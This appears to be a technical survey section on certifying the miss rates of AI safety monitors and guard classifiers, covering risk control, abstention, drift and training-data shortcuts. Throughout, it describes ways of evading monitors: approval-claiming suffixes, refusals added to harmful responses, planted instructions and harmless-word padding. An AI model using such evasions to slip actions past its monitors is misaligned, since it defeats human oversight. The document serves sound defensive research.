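Suppose a monitor catches all *n* harmful items in a test. Its miss rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *m* and the items are independent, the monitor catches all of them with probability (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 items, this is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.05. A monitor that misses 1% or more would therefore pass the test at most about one time in twenty, so the developer can give 1% as an upper bound with 95% confidence. In general, the bound *u* after a test without misses is

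$$
(1-u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

A bound of 0.1% thus takes about 3,000 harmful items without a single miss.

If the monitor misses *k* of the items, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding bound. It finds the miss rate *u* at which *k* or fewer misses would have only a 5% chance:

$$
\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,u^i(1-u)^{n-i} = 0.05
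$$

Auto mode's monitor missed about nine of 52 real cases of overreach, or 17%. The upper bound on its true miss rate is about 28%, and even that assumes future cases will resemble those 52.

Independence matters too. Three hundred rewordings of ten attacks may tell a developer little more than the ten attacks would.

The number of examples needed to certify an error rate rises steeply as the true rate approaches the target. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many a developer needs to certify a rate of at most 10%, with a 5% risk of certifying wrongly. If the true rate is 5%, 179 examples give an 80% chance of success. Certifying fifty categories at once takes 450 examples per category, but if the true rate in each is 9%, it takes 13,407 per category, or about 670,000 in all. If the developer is certifying a miss rate, all of these examples would have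 to be harmful.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

So far, the developer has measured the miss rate of a fixed monitor. In risk control, the developer first names a target miss rate α and a tolerated failure probability δ, then uses labeled calibration data to choose a monitor setting whose miss rate stays below α with probability at least 1 − δ. Statisticians call such methods distribution-free because the methods assume nothing about how the scores are distributed, but the calibration items and future items must come from the same source.

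If a monitor outputs a score, the setting is its threshold. Raising the threshold can only add misses, so the developer can start from a very low one, compute the upper bound on the miss rate at each step up, and keep the last threshold before the bound exceeds α. That threshold gives the fewest false alarms of those that passed.

A simpler variant, conformal calibration, controls the miss rate on average over possible calibration sets. If a new harmful item comes from the same source as *n* harmful calibration examples, each of the *n* + 1 items is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new one scores below all the others with probability at most 1/(*n* + 1). With 19 examples, setting the threshold at the lowest score keeps the average miss rate to at most 5%. With 18 examples, the bound is 5.3%, and the only rule that meets a 5% target is to flag everything.

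Ray (2026) encountered this limit in *What Can Be Enforced?* when calibrating 23 language models as judges of agent instructions. Ray used half of the 35 violations in the data for calibration and half for testing. At a target miss rate of 5%, the procedure made every judge block everything. At 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma 2 9B, missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. A guarantee is thus always available, but with little data it can be useless in practice.

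### Certifying a prompt

Many guards are general language models that a developer has instructed to answer "block" or "allow". They often provide no score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust but can still change the instructions. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) extends risk control to this case.

Their simpler method generates 20 candidate prompts from training data and tests each on separate certification data. Trying 20 prompts gives 20 chances for a bad one to look good by luck, so the method computes each upper bound at a failure probability of δ/20. It discards prompts whose bound exceeds α and, from the rest, picks the one that lets through the largest number of harmless items.

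This fails if none of the 20 is good enough. The second method, CRISP, therefore rewrites prompts over 20 rounds, making a certified prompt more permissive and an uncertified one stricter. Since each rewrite depends on earlier test results, the search could fit the certification data. CRISP prevents this by releasing only coarse information about those results and stopping once it uses up a fixed allowance.

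Jawad and colleagues tested both methods with δ at 10%. The table gives CRISP's results on held-out items for instructions hidden in documents. The certification data for this case included 903 attacks.

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini: attacks missed | GPT-4o mini: harmless items passed | GPT-5.4 mini: attacks missed | GPT-5.4 mini: harmless items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 60% | 90% | 38% | 93% |
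| CRISP, target 10% | 2% | 58% | 1% | 78% |
| CRISP, target 20% | 11% | 86% | 14% | 85% |
| CRISP, target 30% | 20% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

A clearance from GPT-4o mini cut the odds of an attack to about two-thirds of their previous value with the starting prompt, and to about an eighth with the prompt certified at 20%. Nobody had to find out which features the model used to get this improvement. This is good evidence for the view, at least while the items come from the same source.

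CRISP certified a prompt in all twelve combinations of two models, two collections of attacks and three targets, while the simpler method did so in eight. Every certified prompt met its target on the held-out items. The researchers also redrew the data for hidden instructions 50 times. At a 20% target, CRISP found a prompt in 49 of the draws, and all 49 met the target. At 30%, it found one in all 50 draws, again meeting the target each time. The mean miss rates were 9% and 15%, well below the targets, so the method was cautious and probably blocked more harmless items than necessary.

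If the guard's reply is unreadable, the system allows the item, whereas software around *WildGuard* treats such a reply as a failure. Allowing the item fits the view, because an attack that gets through this way counts as a miss, so the bound covers it.

### Abstention and what it costs

A monitor can abstain from deciding a case, usually by passing it to a person. The developer can then require a low error rate only on the cases the monitor decides itself.

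Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower limit on how much abstention this takes. Suppose a system is wrong on a fraction μ of all items, and the target for the automatic verdicts is a smaller fraction α. If a share *p* of the verdicts stays automatic, those may contain errors amounting to at most α*p* of all items. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, can't contain more errors than items. Therefore

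$$
\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}
$$

No statistical method can get around this limit, because it follows from counting errors. Kotte's examples come from tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions. A model with a 24% error rate must abstain on at least 15.6% of items to reach a 10% error rate on the rest. A model with a 42% error rate must abstain on at least 35.6%, and on a hard set of questions with an 80% error rate, the minimum is 78%. The most successful method certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, all with targets of 20% or less.

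The formula also applies to a safety monitor's verdicts, but it covers all wrong verdicts together. A monitor can always meet a target for the miss rate alone by flagging everything, though this produces false alarms.

Real monitors need more abstention than the minimum because they can't reliably identify which of their verdicts are wrong. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested six general language models as content moderators on seven benchmarks. Their average error rate was 26%. When people took over the half of the items on which the models were least confident, the error rate on the other half was 15%. By the formula, people would have needed to take over only about 13% of the items to reach that rate if the models had ranked their errors perfectly. The benefit varied by model. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 14% to 4%, while OLMo-2-7B was still wrong on 25% of the items it kept.

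*CorrectGuard* (2026) tries to improve the ranking with a separate model that predicts whether a guard's verdict is correct. For Qwen3Guard, about 36% of verdicts could then pass without review at an error rate of 10%, so nearly two-thirds still needed review. For agents, *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) let a language model accept, reject or defer. In one simulated environment, the model deferred 18% to 29% of harmless cases when it judged more than a single step. In another, when it judged long stretches of work, it still rejected 75% of the harmless cases it did not defer, compared with 16% for the shortest stretches.

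*READY or Not* (2026) points out that an abstention rate also leaves out what happens to the deferred cases. In Anthropic's experiment, people approving an agent's commands let most of the dangerous ones through. Deferring doubtful cases to reviewers like these would shift the misses from the monitor to the reviewers, so the monitor's own figures would no longer include them.

Abstention is also a poor remedy for benign shortcuts. If a cue appeared in thousands of harmless training examples, a classifier tends to label items with that cue harmless with high confidence, so a harmful item that carries the cue may never reach the people who review uncertain cases.

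### When the items change

All of these guarantees require future harmful items to resemble the calibration items. Ray's measurements of Llama Guard 3 show how much the miss rate can vary between datasets. On a curated set of tool calls, the guard missed 15% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless calls. On instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant commands in the material an agent reads, it missed 46% and wrongly blocked 10%. A clearance therefore cut the odds of harm to about a sixth of their previous value on the tool calls, but only to about half on AgentDojo. The false-alarm rate, which operators can most easily observe, barely changed.

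The 46% is uncertain because it comes from 35 instructions, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 62%. Ray also gave the guard the instructions without their context, and a request to send a payment may look harmful only to a reader who knows that a stranger planted it. The guard was also built to detect harmful content, and Hu's figure for it on six content benchmarks was 34.5%. None of these numbers is wrong, and a defender of the view would say that operators must measure the miss rate on the kind of harm they face.

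That answer works when the monitor is put to a new use, but not when an opponent reacts to the monitor. Ray took the 35 planted instructions and added a short suffix claiming that an administrator had approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges; for Gemma 2 9B it rose from 23% to 80%. The changes for the other three were within the margin of error. The suffix is another case of what Anthropic calls approval-shaped evidence.

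A calibrated threshold offers no protection by itself. Ray calibrated a small judge to miss at most 10% of violations on the curated set, and it missed 3.7%. It missed 88.9% under the most effective disguise tested. The calibration was statistically correct, but the disguised items came from a different source.

These experiments belong to a broader theory of what a monitor can enforce by checking each action before it runs. Software can test some rules exactly, such as a daily spending cap or a ban on sending messages after the user has revoked access. Ray proves that a monitor can enforce a rule without misses or false alarms only if every violation becomes definite at a particular step and the monitor can keep track of the facts it needs. Deciding whether an email contains personal data requires a fallible judge, so the monitor must trade misses against false alarms, and the information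 it uses limits how good that trade-off can be.

For such fallible judgments, suppose a developer calibrates a monitor so that the chance of a harmful run is at most α. If an attacker can change what the judge reads, the guarantee weakens to

$$
P(\text{harmful run}) \le \alpha + H\eta
$$

where *H* is the number of steps and η is the largest increase in the miss rate that the attacker's changes can cause at any threshold. With increases of 20 to 60 points at a single step, little remains of a 10% guarantee.

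The monitor can change the items it judges even without a new attack, because an agent may try something else after a block. In 949 simulated runs under attack, one of Ray's monitors cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of tool calls and reduced the share of tasks completed from 25% to 18%. When 389 runs were repeated with and without the monitor, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. The monitor helped overall, but nobody could have predicted those five attacks from a miss rate measured on recorded runs.

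### Averages and labels

A bound on the overall error rate can also hold while errors are concentrated in one group. If the average over all items is at most α, the rate within a group that makes up a share *p* of them can be as high as α/*p*. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the fields of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient and body of an email. Destination fields, which determine where an action goes, made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% overall limit could permit violations in about 8% of them. On one benchmark, a monitor with a 10% overall limit let through violations in 2.9% of fields, including every destination field that was attacked.

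To fix this, the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of field. This worked for destinations, where they had 145 to 531 calibration examples per model. For credentials they had at most 22, and the lowest limit they could certify averaged between 7% and 64%, depending on the model. The method also requires someone to name the groups beforehand. For example, a developer would have to learn that refusals matter before treating harmful responses that contain a refusal as a group.

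Some certificates bound a guard's score rather than actual harm. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds the risk of a language model's output, but defines risk as one minus the probability that a guard assigns to "safe". If the guard has learned a shortcut that treats some cue as evidence of safety, adding that cue to a harmful output lowers the certified risk. A bound on the miss rate needs labels that don't come from the monitor under test.

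### Recalibration, attack tests and drift alarms

Defenders of the view can reply that operators should keep measuring the miss rate. Operators can recalibrate when conditions change, include attacks in their tests, and watch for drift, meaning a gradual or sudden change in the items the monitor checks.

Recalibration works best for false alarms, since harmless items are plentiful. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that after an update to the underlying model, probes still rank items much as before, but a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate no longer produces that rate. Resetting the threshold on harmless inputs restores the rate if those inputs come from the original population. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that curated harmless prompts can differ substantially from what real users write, so even recalibrating for false alarms requires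 real traffic.

Misses are harder to find because they are among the items the monitor cleared. In the earlier example with a 20% miss rate, about 0.2% of cleared items were harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 500 of them to find one miss. Kotte also proves that when the data can change arbitrarily, no method can guarantee meeting its target if it learns the correct answers only for the items it lets through. Monitor operators often know even less, because people tend to review what the monitor flags. In Kotte's tests, thresholds calibrated on one dataset and used on another failed to meet their target in 14 of 16 cases. A method that received the correct answer for every item, including those on which it abstained, met the target in all 16, mainly because it could abstain whenever certification failed.

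Testing with attacks improves the estimate. Jawad and colleagues took 30 attacks and let an attacker try up to 100 variants of each. Guards produced by two ordinary prompt optimizers let through at least one variant of 80% of the attacks, while the guard that CRISP had certified at 10% let through at most 7%. This is encouraging, but 7% is only two attacks out of 30, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 20%. The researchers also say their guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts.

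In Ray's theory, a developer can restore the guarantee by calibrating to a stricter target that allows for η. This requires an upper limit on η, but trying particular attacks gives only a lower limit, set by the worst attack found. Ray lists how to verify an upper limit as an open problem. Attackers also keep working after the test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which the miss rates of deployed filters rose over months as attacks evolved.

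Drift alarms are meant to make up for the missing labels. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested one that compares the distribution of a classifier's 100 most recent scores with the distribution at the start. The alarm caught about 87% of the changes Leong introduced, on average about 40 items after they began. However, most of these changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which shifts the scores a lot. Harmful prompts would barely change the distribution if they were disguised so that they scored like harmless ones, or if only a few appeared among thousands of ordinary requests.

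Leong also tried a second classifier as a check on the first. After attacks aimed at a classifier called DeBERTa, Llama Guard flagged 37 of the 49 prompts that DeBERTa now cleared. But in a separate test with two closely related classifiers, an attacker with full access to both pushed both scores below the threshold on 11 of 20 prompts.

The reply therefore succeeds where harm comes from a fairly stable source and someone labels a sample of cleared items. An agent's accidental mistakes may qualify, as long as the agent and its tasks don't change much. The reply is much weaker against evaders. The features that led the monitor to clear an item then matter again, because they help predict which changes will make the measured rate inaccurate. Adding refusals to harmful responses roughly doubled *WildGuard*'s miss rate. Anyone who knew that the guard tended to clear refusals could have expected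 this increase, which could not be predicted from the rate on the unmodified responses.

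## The view that better training examples are the remedy

*WildGuard* clears so many refusals because every refusal of a harmful prompt in its training data is labeled "harmless". If harmful responses contained refusals as often as harmless ones, a refusal would no longer help predict the label, so training would not teach the model to rely on it. An evader would then gain nothing by adding a refusal. On this view, shortcuts come from how developers collect examples, and they can remove them by collecting better ones.

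### Four kinds of example

Suppose a developer has collected 200 requests to train a guard, and the cue is a claim to be a reporter.

| | With the claim | Without the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "I'm a reporter. How do burglars choose houses?" (40 examples) | "How do burglars choose houses?" (60 examples) |
| Harmful | "I'm a reporter. How do I break into my neighbor's house unnoticed?" (2 examples) | "How do I break into my neighbor's house unnoticed?" (98 examples) |

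Of the 42 requests with the claim, 40 are harmless, so a guard that clears all of them is right 95% of the time without reading any further. The strength of the cue as evidence is

$$
\log\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{harmless})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{harmful})} = \log\frac{0.40}{0.02} \approx 3
$$

If the claim were equally common in harmless and harmful examples, the fraction would be 1 and its logarithm 0. During training, the harmless and harmful examples containing the claim would push its weight in opposite directions, and the pushes would roughly cancel.

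Developers can write near-miss examples to add to the small number of harmful requests that carry the claim. With 63 more, the claim would appear in 40% of harmful requests. Harmless requests with alarming words are also near misses, and they work against cues that make a guard flag too much.

Rebalancing keeps the existing examples and counts the rare ones more often. Here the two harmful requests with the claim would each have to count about 33 times, and the guard might memorize them. If a cell is empty, like the one for refusals in *WildGuard*'s data, there is nothing to reweight. Rebalancing is also weak when nobody has identified the cue. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tried three such methods on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 53.3% with ordinary training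 and between 49.4% and 58.1% with the three methods.

Minimal pairs are a more ambitious method, in which each harmful example is matched with a harmless one that differs only in the content that decides the label. The two requests in the left column are nearly such a pair. Both contain the claim, so it can't predict the label, and neither can any other feature they share, including features the developer never thought of. But if the edits used to make the pairs also introduce a consistent difference, such as a more scholarly tone in the harmless examples, that difference becomes a new cue.

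A developer can write a policy that describes both the forbidden and the allowed side of a boundary, then have a language model generate examples for all four cells.

### Why weakening a shortcut is not enough

It would be cheaper to leave the training data alone and subtract the shortcut's influence from the finished guard's score. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, tried this with single words as cues. To find words tied to a label in the training data, they computed for each word *w* and label *y*

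$$
\mathrm{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}
$$

The value is high when a word is common and the label appears much more often with the word than without it. In WildGuard's training data, the five entries most strongly tied to the harmless label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Harmless prompts in that dataset tend to be questions, while harmful ones tend to be commands.

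The researchers then built meaningless strings from words tied to the harmful label. WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of these strings as the number of words grew, and flagged them more often than strings of random words. The researchers also added up to 100 words tied to the harmless label to the end of 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of mostly harmless prompts that sound harmful. NemoGuard missed 135 of these prompts and WildGuard missed 20. Based on their detection rates on OR-Bench, they would have missed about 40 and 5 without the extra words. WildGuard's miss rate on prompts therefore rose from under 1% to about 3%, a small effect compared with how much a refusal changed its verdicts on responses.

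Tasawong and colleagues also ran six guards on six public datasets and compared WildGuard's results with the words in each dataset. In five datasets, harmless prompts contain more words tied to the harmful label than to the harmless one, unlike the harmless prompts WildGuard was trained on. On four of these five, only 40% to 69% of the prompts WildGuard flagged were harmful. On the sixth, XSTest, harmless prompts have nearly the same mix of words as in training, and 98.4% of flags were correct.

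The pattern has exceptions. On WildGuard's own test set, 92.6% of flags were correct despite an unfavorable mix. WildGuard also caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, even though their vocabulary resembles that of harmless training prompts. Single words influence this guard, but it evidently learned much more than a list of words.

To weaken the shortcut, the researchers used counterfactual inference. They shuffled the words of a prompt, which preserves the keywords but destroys most of the meaning, and treated the guard's score for the shuffled text as the keywords' contribution. They then subtracted a fraction of it:

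$$
f_{\text{CFI}}(X) = f(X) - \alpha\,\lambda\, f(\text{shuffled } X)
$$

Here *f* is the guard's raw score, *λ* depends on how many of the prompt's words are tied to a label, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. The table shows WildGuard's averages over the six datasets.

| Correction at full strength | Harmful prompts detected | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% |
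| For words tied to the harmless label | 95.0% | 65.1% |
| For words tied to the harmful label | 86.3% | 75.0% |

Each correction reduced one kind of error and increased the other, much as moving a threshold would. The keywords had produced correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, and the guard had no better signal to replace them. Tasawong and colleagues conclude, as gradient starvation would predict, that weakening a shortcut doesn't by itself teach a guard to recognize intent, and that guards must learn to do so in training.

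### Policies that describe both sides

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers learn from examples that a language model generates from a written policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this policy a "constitution" and describes its two lists, one of harmful topics and one of harmless topics. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes buying and purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless list includes common medications and high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for both lists. The developers then translate and paraphrase these texts and combine them with known jailbreak techniques.

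A prototype classifier system resisted attackers well but refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. For a later version, the researchers substantially expanded the harmless list, and the classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The improvement can't be attributed to the harmless list alone, because the researchers also reset the thresholds, varied the training texts more and narrowed the policy to chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader policy, the improved method had a false-alarm rate of about 1.7%. The later version still refused 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers.

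The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flags only 0.05% of real traffic. It also fixed a weakness in the older design, whose output classifier read the guarded model's answer without the prompt. Attackers had persuaded the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and the classifier couldn't see the prompt that explained the code. No set of training examples could have fixed this, because a classifier can't learn to separate a dangerous answer from a harmless one if the two look identical to it. The new classifier reads the prompt and the answer together. In tests with human attackers, it had 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is about half the rate, though two cases are too few to rule out luck. Anthropic made the change without special training, by applying its existing input classifier to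 whole exchanges.

### HaloGuard's harmless mirrors

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a pair of open guard models from Astroware, relies more heavily on near misses. Its written policy divides harmful and harmless requests into 2,940 narrow topics. For each harmful topic, the policy lists the legitimate uses most easily confused with that topic and the vocabulary they share. An entry on accelerants in arson, for example, lists fire investigation as a legitimate use and "pour pattern" as shared vocabulary.

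Every harmful topic then gets a harmless counterpart, which keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but changes the purpose to one from a fixed list of nine, including law, history, journalism, science and crime detection. Of the 1.26 million examples, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, 17% are ordinary harmless ones and 35% are harmful.

The smaller HaloGuard model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, averaged 90.9 on seven benchmarks by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The best of eight other open guards, a model almost nine times its size, averaged 87.0. The smaller HaloGuard missed 9.5% of harmful cases and had a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, so a clearance cut the odds of harm to about a tenth of what they were before the check. The larger HaloGuard, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged about 92.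 Its published error rates conflict, with a miss rate of 7.7% in one place and 9.6% in another, and a false-alarm rate of 4.7% or 3.5%.

The developers argue that the true miss rate is lower. They reviewed 1,420 errors and decided that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts that the benchmark had mislabeled as harmful, such as "Tell me a joke about men". Correcting those labels reduces the smaller model's miss rate to 3.1%. Some of the corrections are hard to dispute, but the developers judged the cases by the same policy that had generated the training data, so the corrected figure partly measures how well the model follows that policy.

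These results do not isolate the effect of the mirrors, because the developers report no version trained without them. The developers also modeled the style of their examples partly on the training sets of four of the seven benchmarks, which could have raised scores on those four.

The HaloGuard developers' work on languages comes closer to an experiment. In an early version, they translated only the harmful training examples. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated the harmless counterparts as well. In the finished smaller model, the false-alarm rate for Chinese, Japanese and Korean was 22.5%, almost the same as the 22.1% for English in that evaluation.

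The repair did not work in every language. The false-alarm rate was 68.5% for Indian languages and 62.7% for Southeast Asian ones. An excess of harmful examples can't explain this, since they made up a smaller share of the Indian-language data (29%) than of the English data (45%). The developers blame a shortage of examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless content in these languages. Making a cue independent of the label removes one reason for a guard to rely on it, but the guard still needs enough good examples to learn what to use instead.

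### Can anyone claim to be a journalist?

A guard that learns to allow questions about arson from journalists, teachers and investigators might learn to clear any request whose sender claims such a purpose. The developer would then have replaced one shortcut to a benign verdict with another, and evaders could easily exploit the new one because anyone can make the claim. Defenders of better training data reply that the training set should also include harmful requests whose senders make the same claims.

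Karne (2026) ran the closest available test in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, using indirect wording as the cue. Karne had a language model write 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness with the same intent. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the bluntest versions at least once in eight attempts, compared with 340 of the indirect ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones, so the model and its monitor tended to let the same requests through.

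Karne then trained copies of Qwen3Guard on different mixtures of examples, using 450 of the requests and keeping the rest for testing. Karne set each copy's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The table's middle columns show detection rates for the indirect test requests that Gemma answers and for harmful requests from another benchmark that use persuasion, such as an appeal to an expert's endorsement. The near misses are 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

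| Training examples | Indirect harmful requests detected | Persuasive harmful requests detected | Indirect harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 8% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 12% | 0.2% |
| The same, plus harmless near misses | 4% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests at three levels of bluntness, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 58% | 16.1% |
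| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 36% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus harmless near misses | 91% | 4% | about 2% |

The third row supports the objection. The near misses are indirect requests on sensitive topics, all labeled harmless, and the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as harmless. It then missed 96% of the indirect harmful requests, so its verdict that an indirect request was harmless was almost worthless.

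The reply holds up for bluntness, the cue that Karne varied. When the training examples included harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness, the guard detected 89% of the indirect harmful requests and rarely flagged indirect harmless ones. The same training raised Llama Guard 3's detection rate from 5% to 90%. The indirect harmless examples were necessary, because guards trained with indirect wording only in harmful requests learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm.

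The last row supports the view less well. The matched examples kept detection of indirect requests high even after Karne added the near misses, but they did not protect against a related cue, persuasion. Detection of persuasive requests fell from 36% to 4%. Karne also found that training on harmful text made the guard react to alarming words. It wrongly flagged 9% of harmless questions such as "how do I kill a Python process", up from 0.4%. A further set of matched examples, combined with a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text, reduced this to 5%, but detection of persuasive requests was then 23% instead of 36%.

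Karne tested the near misses on only one guard and did not single out claims of journalism, education or defense. The developers of HaloGuard, a released guard, followed the reply's advice by adding claims of an educational purpose or of authorization to both harmful and harmless examples, so that these claims would not predict the label. However, they neither trained a version without this step nor reported how often the guard clears harmful requests that make such claims, so their results don't show how well the step answers the objection.

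### Learning how each class produces its examples

All these methods change the data. Generative classifiers change what the model learns from it. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of the label given the text. A generative classifier learns the probability of the text given each label, and then uses Bayes' theorem to pick the label that makes the text most likely:

$$
\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; P(y)\prod_i P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\,y)
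$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th word or word fragment. For text, Li and colleagues train a language model on examples that each begin with a marker for the class. To classify a new text, they run the model once with each marker and compare the results. (HaloGuard's developers also call their guard a "generative classifier", but they mean only that it writes out its label. It still learns the probability of a label given the text.)

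In the invented example, a claim to be a reporter is 20 times as likely in a harmless request as in a harmful one. A generative classifier would take that into account, but it would also have learned that harmless requests rarely contain words about breaking in unnoticed, and those words could easily outweigh the claim.

The method also avoids gradient starvation, because a generative classifier can always improve its prediction of the words, even when the label is certain. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues found that the ordinary classifier's training signal from examples that fit the shortcut quickly faded to almost nothing, while the generative classifier's grew slightly.

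They compared the two approaches on five datasets outside the field of guard models, covering birds, faces, tissue slides, satellite images and online comments. The generative classifier did best on all five, measured by accuracy on the worst group or on data from a new source. On the bird photographs, where the background usually matches the species, worst-group accuracy rose from 32% to 79%. On the comments, the only text dataset, it rose from 36% to 61% with the same network architecture, but overall accuracy fell from 91% to 80%. An operator with few evaders would probably not accept that loss in exchange for better worst-group accuracy.

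Neither generative nor ordinary classifiers are always better. In a simulation with a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time, a simple generative classifier gave the cue almost no weight after 16 examples, while an ordinary one needed thousands. When Li and colleagues made the real feature noisier, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both common and rare cases. They conclude that generative classifiers rely most on the features that agree with the label most consistently. A generative guard trained on *WildGuard*'s data could therefore still learn to mark refusals as safe unless someone added harmful responses that contain refusals.

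## The view that harmless content should never offset harmful content

Better training examples stop a monitor from trusting particular cues, but harmless-looking features can still lower its harm score, so an evader can look for another cue. Spam filters are the longest-studied case. Many filters of the early 2000s gave every word a weight and added the weights up:

$$
\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legitimate})}
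$$

A word *w<sub>i</sub>* raises the score if it is more common in spam and lowers it if it is more common in legitimate email. In an invented example, the first term is zero and the filter blocks any message that scores 2 or more. A message contains "pills" (+2.4), "discount" (+1.1) and "order" (+0.7), so it scores 4.2 and the filter blocks it. The sender then adds five words from ordinary office email, each worth −0.5. The score falls to 1.7 and the filter lets the message through, although the recipient can still read the offer and order the pills.

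*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how many innocuous words a spammer must add to get a message past a filter. The study trained two common types of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled, and set the thresholds so that each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate email. An attacker with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding about 150 words to each message. With feedback from test messages, 30 words were enough. A filter that originally missed 10% of spam would then miss 55%. Before the attack, passing this filter would reduce the odds that a message was spam to 11% of their previous value, but after the attack it would reduce them only to about 60%.

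The more accurate filter was also easier to evade for an attacker with feedback. It missed 31% fewer spam messages than the other filter, but adding 9 well-chosen words was enough to get half of its blocked spam through, compared with 29 for the other. It had learned larger negative weights, which improved its accuracy on ordinary email but also let each well-chosen word offset more of the spam score. A developer who chose between the filters by their miss rates on unmodified spam would have picked the one more vulnerable to this attack.

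Lowd and Meek considered several defenses and found that only frequent retraining on padded spam worked. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, whether or not it was padded. This is the remedy described in the previous section, since padded spam is a harmful example that looks harmless. Retraining works as long as the developer can collect and label new messages faster than spammers can find new words.

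### What an evader can add for free

The third view tries to avoid this race. It holds that whatever an evader can add freely must not count in favor of clearance. A sender can put office vocabulary into any message, just as anyone can put a refusal at the top of a harmful response, so neither should be able to lower a harm score. Let *S* be the content of an item, *o* anything that someone adds to it, and *f* the monitor's harm score. A detector is monotone if

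$$
f(S\cup o)\;\ge\; f(S)\qquad\text{for every addition } o
$$

If a monotone detector flags an item, it also flags every padded version of it. Its miss rate on padded harmful items therefore can't exceed its miss rate on the originals, which the developer can measure without guessing what evaders will add. If the attacker only adds content, the term η in Ray's weakened guarantee, which represents the extra misses an attacker can cause, is zero.

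### Judging a message by its worst part

An early version of the idea kept the summing but confined it to parts of a message. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, split each email into segments and treated it as spam if at least one segment was spam. If *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that segment *j* is spam, their filter computes

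$$
P(\text{spam}) = 1-\prod_j (1-p_j)\;\ge\;\max_j p_j
$$

The result can never be lower than the worst segment's score, even if padding lowers the scores of other segments.

Splitting a message helps only if it separates the harmless padding from the suspicious words. The researchers tested several ways of splitting on email from a public collection of 36,674 messages. They added as many as 500 harmless words to half of the spam and set each threshold so that 90% of the flagged messages were spam.

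| Filter | Spam detected, no padding | Spam detected, 500 words added to half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the whole message | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Message cut into two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Words sorted into suspicious, neutral and harmless groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Because half of the spam had no padding, a detection rate near 50% means a filter caught almost none of the padded messages. Cutting messages in half helped until the padding was long enough to outweigh the suspicious words in both halves. When the researchers scattered harmless words throughout each message, the detection rate with halving fell further, to 50.6%. Sorting the words into groups worked much better because the added words went into the harmless group wherever they appeared.

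Another version of the filter discarded the neutral and harmless groups. Padding had no effect on this version, but it never detected more than 75.7% of spam. The harmless words had evidently helped the filter classify ordinary messages.

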